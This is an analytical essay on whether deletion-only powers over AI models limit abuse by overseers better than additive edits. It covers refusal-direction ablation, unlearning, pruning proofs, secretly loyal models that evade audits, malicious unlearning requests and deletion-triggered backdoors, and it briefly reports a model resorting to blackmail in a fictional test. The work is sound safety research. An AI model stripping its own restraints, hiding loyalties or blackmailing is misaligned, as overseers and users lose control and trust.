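# Are removal-only interventions on AI models safer than additive ones?

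## What it means to remove something from a model or add something to it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An overseer is a person or body with authority to change a model during or after its training. In a removal-only intervention, the overseer intends only to delete or silence something that the model or its training data already contains, such as knowledge of how to make a pathogen or a habit of flattering users. In an additive intervention, the overseer intends to put in a value, fact, trait or behaviour. An overseer can usually do both. If removal-only interventions were safer, that would be a reason to let overseers remove things but not add them. Judging whether they are safer requires knowing what both kinds of change do to a model, and the two are harder to tell apart than their names suggest.

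### Where an overseer can step in

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model computes. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, so they change from one text to the next while the weights stay fixed. At each layer, or stage of the computation, the activations for a piece of text form a vector, a long list of numbers written as h in the formulas below. A direction is a vector in the same space that tracks a concept, such as truthfulness. The further h lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept figures in what the model is computing. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) treat this picture as an approximation that is good enough to act on, and acknowledge that it may not hold for every concept, layer or model.

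Researchers can find a direction with simple arithmetic. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. They ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages. In every model they tried, a single direction found this way controlled refusal.

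An overseer can remove or add things at any of five points: the training data, the training itself, the finished weights, the activations while the model runs, and the system prompt (a developer's written instructions, placed before the user's request).

| Point | Ways to remove | Ways to add |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Filter documents out | Mix in documents written for the purpose |
| Training | Unlearning | Fine-tuning on examples or documents |
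| Weights | Set weights to zero, or cut a direction out of them | Edit a stored fact |
| Activations | Ablation | Steering |
| Instructions | Tell the model to avoid a topic | Tell the model to adopt a belief or role |

Ostermann and colleagues compare a model's behaviour to a path through a landscape, where fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, an instruction moves the starting point, and steering bends the path. Where developers intervene also determines how long the change lasts. Fine-tuning is hard to reverse, and every copy of the model includes the new weights. An overseer can switch steering on and off between requests, which Ostermann and colleagues warn makes it harder to attribute a deployed system's behaviour to anyone.

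### Operations that remove

Data filtering removes material from the training data before the developer trains the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats a fresh training run on the reduced data as removal in the strict sense. If the reduced data contains no pages from a web domain, that domain's pages cannot have affected the new model's weights. However, the developer must pay to train a whole new model and can remove only material that someone can find and list. A developer can delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman that a search turns up, but photographs of people in Spiderman costumes may remain, and a model can combine what is left to produce the character.

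Pruning sets some of a finished model's weights to zero, and the pattern of kept and deleted weights is called a mask. Ablation deletes a component of the model, or the part of the activations that lies along a direction. The simplest form replaces a component's output with zero, but later parts of the model still take that zero as input. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing a value deletes the information it carried and may also insert false information, so that the model treats the text as if it were a different one. They call this insertion "spoofing". To measure it, they gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, sentences in which it had to supply the right one of two names, and compared replacing a component's output with zero to replacing it with the constant that did the least damage. For the median component, the best constant did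 only 11.1% of the damage that zero did. Neither replacement carries any information about the sentence, so nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing.

Ablating a direction is more selective. Let r be a direction of length 1. The dot product h·r measures how far h lies along r, and the operation subtracts exactly that much:

h becomes h − (h·r)r

Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every position in the text. They also showed that editing the weights can make the deletion permanent. Replacing each weight matrix W that feeds the activations with W − r(rᵀW) prevents the model from producing anything along r. The edited model gives the same outputs as the original model with the deletion applied as it runs.

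Unlearning is a change to a trained model after which it should behave as if it had never learned certain material. That material is the forget set, F; the material on which performance must survive is the retain set, R. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, survey the methods, and a common pattern among them is further training that lowers a sum of two terms, L = L_forget + λL_retain, where the number λ sets how much weight preservation gets. In the simplest version,

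L = E_F[log p(y | x)] − λE_R[log p(y | x)]

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the continuation y after the text x, and E is an average over the set. The forget term falls when the model gives the forget set a lower probability. For example, if p drops from 0.5 to 0.01, its logarithm drops from −0.69 to −4.61. The forget term has no lower limit, so it gives training no stopping point, and this method, called gradient ascent, can wreck a model's general abilities. The retain term favors a higher probability for the retain set. Some researchers replace it with a penalty on the difference between the new model's predictions and the original's.

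Other methods change the forget term. Representation misdirection trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text move toward a fixed random vector. One analysis that Barez and colleagues cite attributes a significant part of the effect to noise that overwhelms the activations when hazardous content comes up, rather than to any loss of knowledge. A task-vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set, which makes the copy better at the unwanted material, and then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Other methods train the model on substitute text. For the Harry Potter books, researchers replaced every named entity with an anonymous counterpart.

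### Operations that add

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), the activations h become h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the behaviour associated with v, and a negative α weakens or reverses it.

Editing a stored fact changes the weights instead. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, explain the method on the example of the Eiffel Tower. A matrix W in the middle of the model acts as a lookup table: the subject "Eiffel Tower" produces a key vector k, and Wk is a value vector that holds "Paris". To make the model answer "Rome", one picks the value v that stands for Rome and sets

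W becomes W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the edit is exact for this fact. For any other key q, the output shifts by (v − Wk)(kᵀq)/(kᵀk). This shift is zero only when q is perpendicular to k, so editing one fact can change the output for others. AlphaEdit, the method in the study's title, confines the update to directions perpendicular to the keys of protected facts.

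Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It is called distillation when the aim is to imitate another model by training on its outputs. Fine-tuning can add much richer content than a one-line edit. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of making a 70-billion-parameter model treat false claims as true, such as the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). The methods were instructions in the system prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook pages, mixed with as much ordinary web text. AlphaEdit's changes failed to carry over to related tasks. Instructions carried over well, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. After fine-tuning, the model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and defended such claims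 in debate, though claims that flatly contradict basic knowledge remained brittle.

The same technique can instil values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models on documents about Claude's "constitution", the company's statement of how Claude should act, on stories in which AIs behave well, and on conversations in which Claude advises people with ethical dilemmas. In one experiment, training on both the documents and the stories cut how often a model resorted to blackmail in a fictional test from 65% to 19%. Developers can also mix such documents into earlier stages of training, as did several projects listed in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026).

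### A worked example

In a toy model whose activations are two numbers, let r = (1, 0) be the direction for sentiment, so that a positive first number means favourable writing about some subject and a negative one means hostile writing. If a text produces the activation h = (3, 4), then h·r = 3, and ablation gives (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4). This removes the sentiment and leaves the second number unchanged. Steering with α = −5 instead gives (3, 4) − 5(1, 0) = (−2, 4), which installs the opposite trait, so the model writes with hostility.

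Steering with α = −3 would also have given (0, 4) on this text. On a milder text with h = (1, 4), it gives (−2, 4), while ablation still gives (0, 4). Ablation subtracts exactly the amount that is there. With steering, the overseer picks the amount, and if it is too large, what looks like removal becomes addition in the opposite direction.

This suggests that ablation is the safer of the two if zero is neutral, which it may not be. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts interventions on a single scale, where +1 is the untouched model, −1 is the model's value on a matching text of the opposite kind, and 0 is the midpoint, where the signal is actually gone. Suppose the first number is 3 for the text above and −1 for its hostile counterpart. The midpoint is then 1, so ablation, which sets the number to 0, overshoots it and lands at −0.5 on the scale, halfway to full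 inversion. Steering to −2 lands at −1.5. If the hostile text's number were −3, ablation would hit the midpoint exactly. The midpoint depends on the data, but the formula for ablation doesn't take it into account. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the same criticism and describes a model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, that produced nonsense after ablation.

How much this matters probably varies with the trait. In online comments on the refusal work, Arditi offered a rough, tentative mental model in which sentiment is continuous and has an opposite, so steering works in both directions, while refusal is more like a switch that ablation turns off, with no obvious opposite. If so, overshooting is mainly a danger for traits that have opposites.

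### Removal as intent, operation and result

"Removal" can refer to the overseer's aim, the change a procedure makes to the model's weights, or the state of the model afterwards. A procedure often counts as removal in one of these senses but not another. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) adapts fact editing to remove knowledge, by making "I don't know" the new answer to a question. The operation is still an insertion, the same one that would make a model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but with different text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classes fact editing as suppression of behaviour, because it changes the place where a fact is most prominent but not every place where the fact has left a trace.

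Most unlearning is likewise intended to remove something but works by ordinary training. The procedure adjusts weights in whichever direction lowers the loss, and nothing restricts it to deletion. Bogen and colleagues say such methods resemble alignment, the training of models to behave as their developers wish, more than unlearning. The retain term in the loss above is the standard training loss on whatever text the overseer has labeled "retain", so an overseer who included documents praising a government would be using a removal method to add something to the model. Pruning and directional ablation are removal in operation as well as intent, but they can still add a behavior. For example, a model without its refusal direction becomes willing to help with harmful requests.

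Results are the hardest to establish. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) sets two conditions for removing a behaviour: the model must now do badly at it, and must still do well at everything distinct from it. Researchers check the first with tests such as WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. But *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) proves that no finite set of tests can certify removal. For any list of test inputs, there is a network that, after certain neurons are deleted, fails on every listed input in the target region but keeps the skill elsewhere in that region. The proof shows only that such networks exist, and the region where the skill survives may be tiny, so a model's failure on a test is still decent evidence that the skill is gone.

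### Three questions in one

Whether removal is "safer" is therefore at least three questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

How much harm an overseer with bad aims could do under rules that allow only deletion depends on the operation performed, not the intent behind it. An outsider can check whether someone only set weights to zero, but cannot check in the same way what that person intended. A rule that permits anything done with the intent to remove would also permit most kinds of training.

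Durability is how well a change lasts. Someone with access to the weights can try a relearning attack, which uses brief fine-tuning to bring back what unlearning was supposed to have deleted. An added value may also fade with later training.

Side effects are any changes other than the intended one. Researchers look for them by comparing the model's performance before and after the intervention on tasks it wasn't meant to affect, often using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

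## The argument that deletion-only powers limit abuse

A deletion-only rule would let overseers remove things from a model but never add anything. It is meant to guard against overseers who want the model to serve them, or who begin to want this once they hold power. Nobody seems to have published a full argument for such a rule on edits to AI models, so this section reconstructs one, mostly from writing on the related question of who should control a superintelligent AI.

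### Off switches and steering wheels

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagined an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Its programmers could in effect take over the world by adjusting it to their own taste, so he denied them any right to tinker with it once it was running. He allowed them to stop it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome in advance and answer only go or stop. *Moral hazards in AGI development*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses "moral hazard" to mean the temptation that people directing a powerful AI would face. It warns anyone who recommends oversight as the cure to think hard about moral hazard in the overseers.

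A veto is still a form of influence, because programmers who reject one outcome and try again are choosing among outcomes. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, "equating to 1.6 bits of influence over the future" (a choice among N options carries log₂ N bits). He wrote that flipping through acceptable solutions in search of a personal favourite was gerrymandering, and he warned against going through as many as sixteen, which would be 4 bits.

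An overseer who may keep or delete each of n items chooses among 2ⁿ possible models, which is n bits of choice. With one item, the overseer has only an off switch. With twenty, there are about a million models to choose from. An overseer who may zero any weight in a model with a billion weights has a billion bits of choice. Developers commonly store a weight as a 16-bit number, so freedom to rewrite every weight gives only sixteen times as many bits. These figures are upper limits, since many of the combinations would give a broken model or one much like the original. But they show that deletion-only powers range from switching a model off to something close to steering it.

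### The steps and their premises

The argument runs as follows, with the premise that each step needs in brackets.

1. Overseers who can insert values can insert loyalty to themselves. (They can do so without others noticing.)
2. Overseers who can only delete must work with what the model already contains. (Deletion never creates a harmful behaviour that was absent before.)
3. Other people can list and audit deletions more easily than additions. (Someone who knows what an overseer deleted can tell what the deletion did.)
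4. Parties who disagree about values can more easily agree on what to forbid than on what to instil. (Deletion can carry out what they agree to forbid.)
5. So a deletion-only rule leaves less room for abuse.

Step 1 has good experimental support. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to the model's users or auditors. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built examples by fine-tuning open models of three sizes. The models were trained to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would help one particular politician. They did this in about 70% of matching test conversations and almost never in others. Auditors tried five techniques that need no access to the weights, such as asking the model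 directly or writing the start of its answer for it. They found nothing unless they already knew who the politician was, and even then no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, whose premise is the weakest of the four. Deleting the word "not" from "do not obey unlawful orders" creates a new and worse instruction. There are also proofs that deletion alone can create new behaviour in some neural networks. The premise is even weaker for training data, because the model is trained after the deletion. An overseer who filters out every critical article about a politician adds nothing to the data, but the developer then trains the model on the praise that remains.

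Step 3 holds for the operation itself, because an auditor can check that an overseer only zeroed weights, whereas almost any new set of weights could have come from fine-tuning. But nobody can tell from a list of ten thousand zeroed weights what the model will now do.

Cheng (2026) makes a more general case for negative feedback in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper about which feedback developers should train on. Cheng argues that "What is wrong with this answer?" has discrete, checkable replies, such as that it contains instructions for violence, while the reply to "Which answer is better?" depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they want the answer for. Cheng also argues that prohibitions accumulate without conflict, because each new one only shrinks the set of permissible answers.

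This argument may well hold for prohibitions on outputs, but it doesn't hold for deletions inside a model. A ban on malware shrinks the set of answers the model will give, while deleting its refusals expands that set. Developers usually enforce such bans by training, not by deletion. Cheng also concedes that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions, so someone would still have to instil them.

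Step 4 has the same difficulty. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, observe that the US government would not want an AI that might try to overthrow it, and that China's leaders would not want AIs in foreign militaries that would help to overthrow the Communist Party. These preferences are compatible, even if the two governments agree on little else. MacAskill and Davidson propose working out such a zone of acceptability in advance, an approach they call "compromise alignment". But somebody has to train in a model's disposition to refuse to help with a coup, so even if the two governments agreed on every prohibition, there might be nothing to delete.

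People may be able to agree on more than prohibitions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Yudkowsky's proposal, gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, but both might accept an AI that uses the rules of probability to work out the mass itself. They would then be agreeing on a procedure that the developer has to add to the AI.

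### What a deletion-only overseer could still do

The rule gives real protection against planted loyalties. It forbids the method that Lamerton and Roger used, so an overseer would have to find favouritism already in the model and narrow it by deletion. One of their comparisons suggests that narrowing might make a loyalty more specific. A model trained only on examples of the loyal behaviour also encouraged action on behalf of the wrong politicians, mostly ones from a similar camp, in 19 of 100 test conversations. A model whose training data also included examples of refusal did this in none. They narrowed the loyalty by training, which a strict rule would forbid, but an overseer might get a similar result by deleting a model's favour towards particular people.

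A deletion-only rule does not prevent censorship, because a censor only needs to delete. An overseer could remove a model's knowledge of a massacre, an opposition party or the arguments for one side of a referendum. In the last case, the model would probably nudge its users towards the other side, so enough selective deletion would amount to propaganda.

The rule also doesn't protect restraints such as refusal and honesty, which is its most serious gap. Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction stopped most refusals in the models they studied. MacAskill and Davidson recall the Soviet coup of 1991, when the plotters ordered a special forces unit, Alpha Group, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. AIs that do the work of soldiers and officials could also refuse such orders,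 unless someone has deleted their tendency to refuse. *Law-Following AI*, a legal article, uses the term "AI henchmen" for government agents that their designers have not built to follow the law, and argues that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny. An overseer who deletes the restraints doesn't need to add loyalty to a particular person, because the model already obeys whoever gives the orders.

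A defender of the deletion-only rule could answer that an overseer gains less from an obedient model than from a loyal one. A model that will do anything for anyone would also obey the overseer's rivals. Its willingness to do harm becomes obvious as soon as someone makes a harmful request, whereas a narrow loyalty can stay hidden even from people looking for it. This answer is reasonable for a model that the public can use, but much weaker for a private copy inside a ministry or laboratory, where no outsider gives it orders or tests it.

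An overseer can also sabotage a model by deletion alone. A medical model that has lost its information about one drug interaction but still answers confidently may be worse than no model. By contrast, Yudkowsky thought that stopping an AI altogether before the last irrevocable decision would leave humanity "no worse off than before". A corrupt overseer could even use the threat of deletion to extract favours from a company whose product it can cripple at will.

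### Who decides, and who trains

The obvious fix is to protect restraints from deletion, but then someone has to decide which of a model's habits are restraints. A ruling party would call a model's refusal to discuss it a restraint, while the party's opponents would call it censorship. Cheng could reply that many errors are plain matters of fact, such as getting the capital of Germany wrong, but most things a corrupt overseer would want to delete are not. Yudkowsky expected that if he wrote a list of ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. *The proposal to add a last judge to an AI* makes the related point that having an off switch doesn't make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at.

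Arbital offers a nearly neutral standard for what to remove. Suppose an AI worked out what humanity would want on reflection, and the answer was horrifying. As a fallback, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's decision-making that would, given unchecked power, act with no concern for others. The project's contributors, represented by what they would want on reflection, could then accept or reject the result but not correct it in detail. People who accept overriding others have little ground to object to this exclusion. A similar standard for present models might let overseers delete only dispositions to gain power over people. Overseers would still need someone to judge which dispositions qualify, but that person would have much less room for choice.

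Another objection is that the rule leaves the power to add with whoever trained the model first. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* singles out senior executives and technical leads at the leading AI companies, who have direct access to training infrastructure, can bypass monitoring and will be among the last people to lose their roles to automation. If the rule binds only outside overseers, these insiders can still plant a secret loyalty. If it binds everyone from some date onwards, any loyalty they planted earlier stays in the model until someone finds and deletes it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether anyone can remove such a loyalty without knowing its trigger. It advises companies to adopt "zero-trust" control of access to the training pipeline, even for executives.

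The deletion-only rule is best defended as half of a division of powers, where developers add and overseers delete. Arbital describes a stricter arrangement for an AI that carries out particular tasks, in which the programmers and the overseers must both agree to a task before the AI begins it. Each group must also need the other's agreement in practice. If the overseers could have the technology rebuilt within a month to respond only to them, requiring the programmers' consent would do little to restrain them. By the same reasoning, an overseer's deletion does little if the developer can quietly retrain the model the following week.

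The rule would also hinder honest overseers. Arbital describes a trade-off between moral hazard and debugging. Programmers who never look at what their AI plans to do aren't tempted to override it, but they also can't catch a fatal mistake. Likewise, overseers who aren't allowed to add anything can't repair a model that lacks something. For example, they couldn't train a model on documents and stories, as Anthropic did to make blackmail rarer.

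### A proposal to subtract traits

*Train for incorrigibility, then reverse it (Shutdown Problem Contest Submission)* is a proposal to make an AI safe by subtraction. It concerns corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. It won an honorary mention in a contest that, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), drew 118 submissions and awarded five such mentions.

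The author supposes that incorrigibility is the sum of several traits, such as situational awareness, power-seeking and persuasiveness, none of which is enough to produce it alone. A developer would apply the task-vector method to a partly trained model, with one fine-tuned copy for each trait. If the model has weights θ and the copy with trait i has weights θᵢ, the developer subtracts all the differences:

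θ becomes θ − Σᵢ(θᵢ − θ)

Training resumes from there, and the developer can repeat the cycle many times. This approach is attractive because it may be easier to train a model to have a trait than to lack it. In earlier experiments that the author cites, subtracting a toxicity vector left a language model less toxic and better at predicting text than fine-tuning on non-toxic text did. The author acknowledges that the differences may not add together as assumed, that the model may come out corrigible but incompetent, and that beyond a certain level of capability it may quickly rediscover the removed traits.

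The scheme would be a poor limit on overseers. It depends on the power to add, because someone has to create the power-seeking copy before subtracting it. The subtraction can also go beyond removing a trait, and the author hopes it will make the model averse to each one. If it can do that, an overseer could train a copy to despise him, subtract the difference and end up with a model that admires him. He could then describe the whole procedure as removing hostility.

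### Narrower rules

If overseers could delete only what was on a fixed list, published before anyone knew who would use it, their power would be much closer to that of an off switch. With five items on the list, such as the production of nerve agents, they would have at most five bits of influence, one for each choice to delete or keep an item, and they could not delete refusal or honesty. But the list could still be abused through the way its items are defined. In practice, each item is a forget set, the data used to make the model unlearn something, and whoever compiles it can slip in other material, for instance by counting vaccine research as knowledge of biological weapons.

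Requiring several signatures deals better with one-sided censorship. Suppose three parties each want ten deletions, and all three agree on only two. The model may lose up to 26 items if each party can act alone, but only two if all three must sign. Signatures give no protection when the signatories want the same bad thing, as a government and its contractor might both want a model that never refuses. This is a reason to include signatories whose interests conflict. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, similarly recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders, as well as enforce rules against misuse and audit for secret loyalties.

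Public logs would also help limit abuse, but at least as much for additions as for deletions. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rate how concerning they looked. It picked out planted conversations even when they were only about 3% of the data, though with lower precision than at larger shares. Auditors who applied the five techniques to the model trained on the 3% mixture found nothing, even when they knew the politician's name. If a complete record of the training data can expose a planted loyalty, there is less reason to forbid additions outright.

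Deletion would keep some advantage even with full logs. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that traits can pass into a model through training text that looks innocent, so inspectors could read every document and still miss its purpose. An overseer who zeroes weights in a finished model has no text in which to hide a trait. But inspectors would still have to test the model before and after each deletion to see what it changed.

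## Proofs and attack experiments: what deletion alone can put into a model

The case for a deletion-only rule assumes that deletion never creates a harmful behaviour that was absent before, which is false of neural networks in general. Deleting weights can provably turn a large random network into a close copy of almost any smaller network, including a harmful one. Security researchers have also built models in which an ordinary deletion sets off harmful behaviour. How much these results count against the rule depends on how freely overseers may choose what to delete and on who had access to the model before them.

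### A theorem about pruning

In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved that a large enough network with random, untrained weights, though useless as it stands, contains a good approximation of any target network of bounded size. Setting the other weights to zero leaves that approximation. Frankle and Carbin had earlier conjectured, in their "lottery ticket hypothesis", that a random network contains a small part that can match the whole once both have been trained. Malach and colleagues' result is stronger because their part needs no training.

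The theorem has conditions. In the target network F, each neuron before the last layer adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and outputs σ(z) = max(z, 0). The inputs to F are vectors of length at most 1. The weights must be small: in a layer with m inputs, no weight may be larger than 1/√m in size, and no layer's weight matrix may lengthen a vector. If F has l layers, the random network needs 2l, with weights drawn evenly from −1 to 1. It must also be much wider than F. The necessary width grows with the size of F and with 1/ε, where ε is the largest error allowed, but only as a polynomial and not exponentially. Then, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, some mask leaves a network G such that

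|G(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every allowed input x

Up to a constant factor, G has no more weights left than F has.

The proof builds one neuron of F at a time. Suppose the neuron multiplies an input x by a weight w. Any number a equals σ(a) − σ(−a), so wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx), and the random network needs one path for each term. Each path runs from x through a hidden neuron, with a weight W going in and a weight u coming out. Once the mask has deleted the hidden neuron's other inputs, the path contributes u·σ(Wx). For w = 0.35, a path with W = 0.7 and u = 0.5 contributes 0.35x when x is positive, and a path with W = −0.7 and u = −0.5 does so when x is negative. For example, at x = −1 the second path contributes −0.5 × 0.7 = −0.35.

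A random layer is unlikely to contain exactly these weights, but a wide enough layer will contain some that are nearly right. To approximate a neuron with d inputs to within an error of ε, the proof by Malach and colleagues requires many more than d/ε hidden neurons. With 1,000 inputs and an error of 0.01, that is well over 100,000 hidden neurons, and the mask keeps only about 2,000 of the weights leading into them. Each layer of F takes up two layers of the random network, so the random network has to be twice as deep as F.

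Later work is much less wasteful. Pensia and colleagues showed in 2020 that one can add up several kept weights instead of looking for a single weight that matches. Suppose a positive signal reaches a neuron along five parallel paths with strengths 0.7, −0.4, 0.25, 0.1 and −0.15. Together they multiply the signal by the sum of their strengths, and deletion changes that sum:

| Paths kept | Signal multiplied by |
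|---|---|
| All five | 0.5 |
| 0.7 and −0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 and 0.1 | 0.35 |
| −0.4 and 0.1 | −0.3 |

So deletion can strengthen a connection, weaken it or reverse it. If the signal stood for praise of a politician, keeping only −0.4 and 0.1 would turn the praise into criticism. Five paths have 32 subsets, and twelve have 4,096. With twelve random strengths between −1 and 1, some subset will usually add up to within 0.01 of 0.35. It would take about 300 random weights to have a 95% chance that at least one of them is that close by itself.

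The theorem shows only that a suitable mask exists. Malach and colleagues point out that no efficient method can be sure of finding the best mask, because it would also solve a learning problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. Ordinary training faces the same obstacle in theory and still works well in practice, so this offers little protection. A better reason for caution about applying the theorem to language models is that it covers simple networks with random weights, while language models have a more complicated structure and their weights aren't random. The random network must also be far larger than the target. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model's other abilities survive, so an overseer who pruned a chatbot into a propaganda model might end up with a much less capable model.

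Deleting whole neurons is weaker than deleting individual weights. Malach and colleagues proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, deleting neurons is equivalent to training only the output weights and leaving the hidden layer random. Earlier work had shown that such a network can't efficiently approximate even one neuron of the sort described above. This suggests that allowing overseers to delete only large components would remove much of their power to create new behaviour, though the proof applies only to shallow random networks.

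### Masks over random weights

Good masks are fairly easy to find. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze the random weights of small image classifiers and trained only the mask. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best masked network labelled 95.3% of test images correctly, compared with 97.7% for the same network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 65.4% and 75.4%. Guessing gives 10% on both. They also reported 98.0% and 76.5% for masked networks whose surviving weights they had replaced and rescaled, which goes beyond deletion.

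Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, obtained a similar result on ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs. They gave every weight a score, kept the highest-scoring weights in each layer, and trained only the scores. A large random network that kept 30% of its weights reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a standard trained network about the size of the part they kept. The large network reached 78.1% when its weights were trained and none were removed. The result depended on how they drew the random weights, since 73.3% came from weights that had the same size throughout a layer and differed only in sign, while weights drawn from a bell curve gave 68.0%.

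The random weights contained no information about digits or photographs. All the information came from the choice of which weights to delete, because the researchers trained their masks on the same labelled images they would otherwise have used to train the weights. Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training. A ban on adding therefore does little to constrain someone who can use training to choose the deletions.

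Aladago and Torresani (2021), in *Slot Machines*, trained a network without deleting any connections. They gave each connection a few fixed random values and trained the network to select one. With two values per connection, the same number of choices as keeping or deleting it, a six-layer network reached 85.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With eight, it did better than the same network with ordinary training. The power of masks therefore probably comes from the number of choices they offer, not from zero being one of them.

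These experiments all started from random weights, whereas an overseer would start from a trained model. But Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work that used trained masks to adapt one existing network to several tasks, so the technique isn't limited to random networks.

### Counting the choices

By Yudkowsky's measure, an overseer who may delete any combination of a model's 1,000 components has 1,000 bits of choice. Limiting the number of deletions can greatly reduce this. If the overseer must delete exactly 10 components, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to do so, or 78 bits of choice.

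| Deletions from a list of 1,000 components | Bits of choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 78 |
| 100 | 464 |
| 500 | 995 |
| Any number | 1,000 |

The experiments fit this pattern. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and their worst when they kept nearly all or nearly none. They attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is greatest when about half the weights are kept. Widening the random network while keeping the same number of weights also helped, because it increased the number of possible masks. In the ImageNet experiment, the choice of which 30% of the 69 million weights to keep could encode about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. By comparison, 78 bits is about ten characters of plain text.

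The number of deletions and the freedom to choose them therefore matter more than the ban on adding. Suppose a model's activations are vectors of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits. An overseer who edits one stored fact picks a new value vector, which allows up to 65,536 bits of choice. That is hundreds of times more than picking ten deletions from a list of 1,000, but far less than choosing freely which of billions of weights to delete.

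The count works only if the list of components is fixed in advance. An overseer who may ablate any direction makes one deletion but picks 4,096 numbers to specify it, and so has about as much choice as someone who edits a fact. Conversely, someone following a rule to zero the smallest half of a model's weights makes billions of deletions but has no choice about which ones.

Limiting how many bits an overseer can specify doesn't limit the harm that can result. A single yes-or-no choice is enough to delete a model's refusal direction, or to release something that another person has hidden in the model. Most of the attack studies are about the second danger.

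### Deletion requests that ruin a model

Privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased, so some companies may have to delete people's data from their models on request. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could do to image classifiers with such requests, without planting anything in the training data. The attacker asked the system to unlearn between 10 and 100 carefully altered images that looked much like real training images. Accuracy on test images fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet when the attacker could see the model's weights, and to 8.5% and 1.3% when the attacker could only query the model.

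In the main experiments, the attacker had some of the training images and knew which unlearning method the system used, but the attack could work without either. Attacks that began with random pixels cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 67 percentage points. Huang and colleagues could also target one class of images while accuracy on the others fell by less than 10 points. A corrupt overseer might find this useful, because a model that fails on one subject attracts less attention than one that fails on everything.

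It is debatable whether this counts as deletion. The altered images had never been in the training data, so there was nothing to remove. Because the system unlearned them by gradient ascent, the attacker was in effect supplying training data. One defence is to accept only genuine records, but none of the six checks Huang and colleagues tried could reliably filter out subtle alterations without also rejecting many legitimate requests.

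A stricter system could look up the closest stored image and unlearn that instead. The attacker could then choose only which real images to name, but even that choice can do some damage. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine training images and had the model unlearn each set. The model's error rate on the data it was supposed to retain was 3.8% after unlearning an ordinary set and 30.9% after unlearning the worst one. Specifying one set out of 3,000 takes fewer than 12 bits of information.

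### Backdoors that appear after a deletion

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a classifier might read traffic signs correctly but call every sign a speed limit when there is a small white square in the corner of the picture. Researchers usually measure the attack's success by the share of images with the trigger that get the attacker's chosen label.

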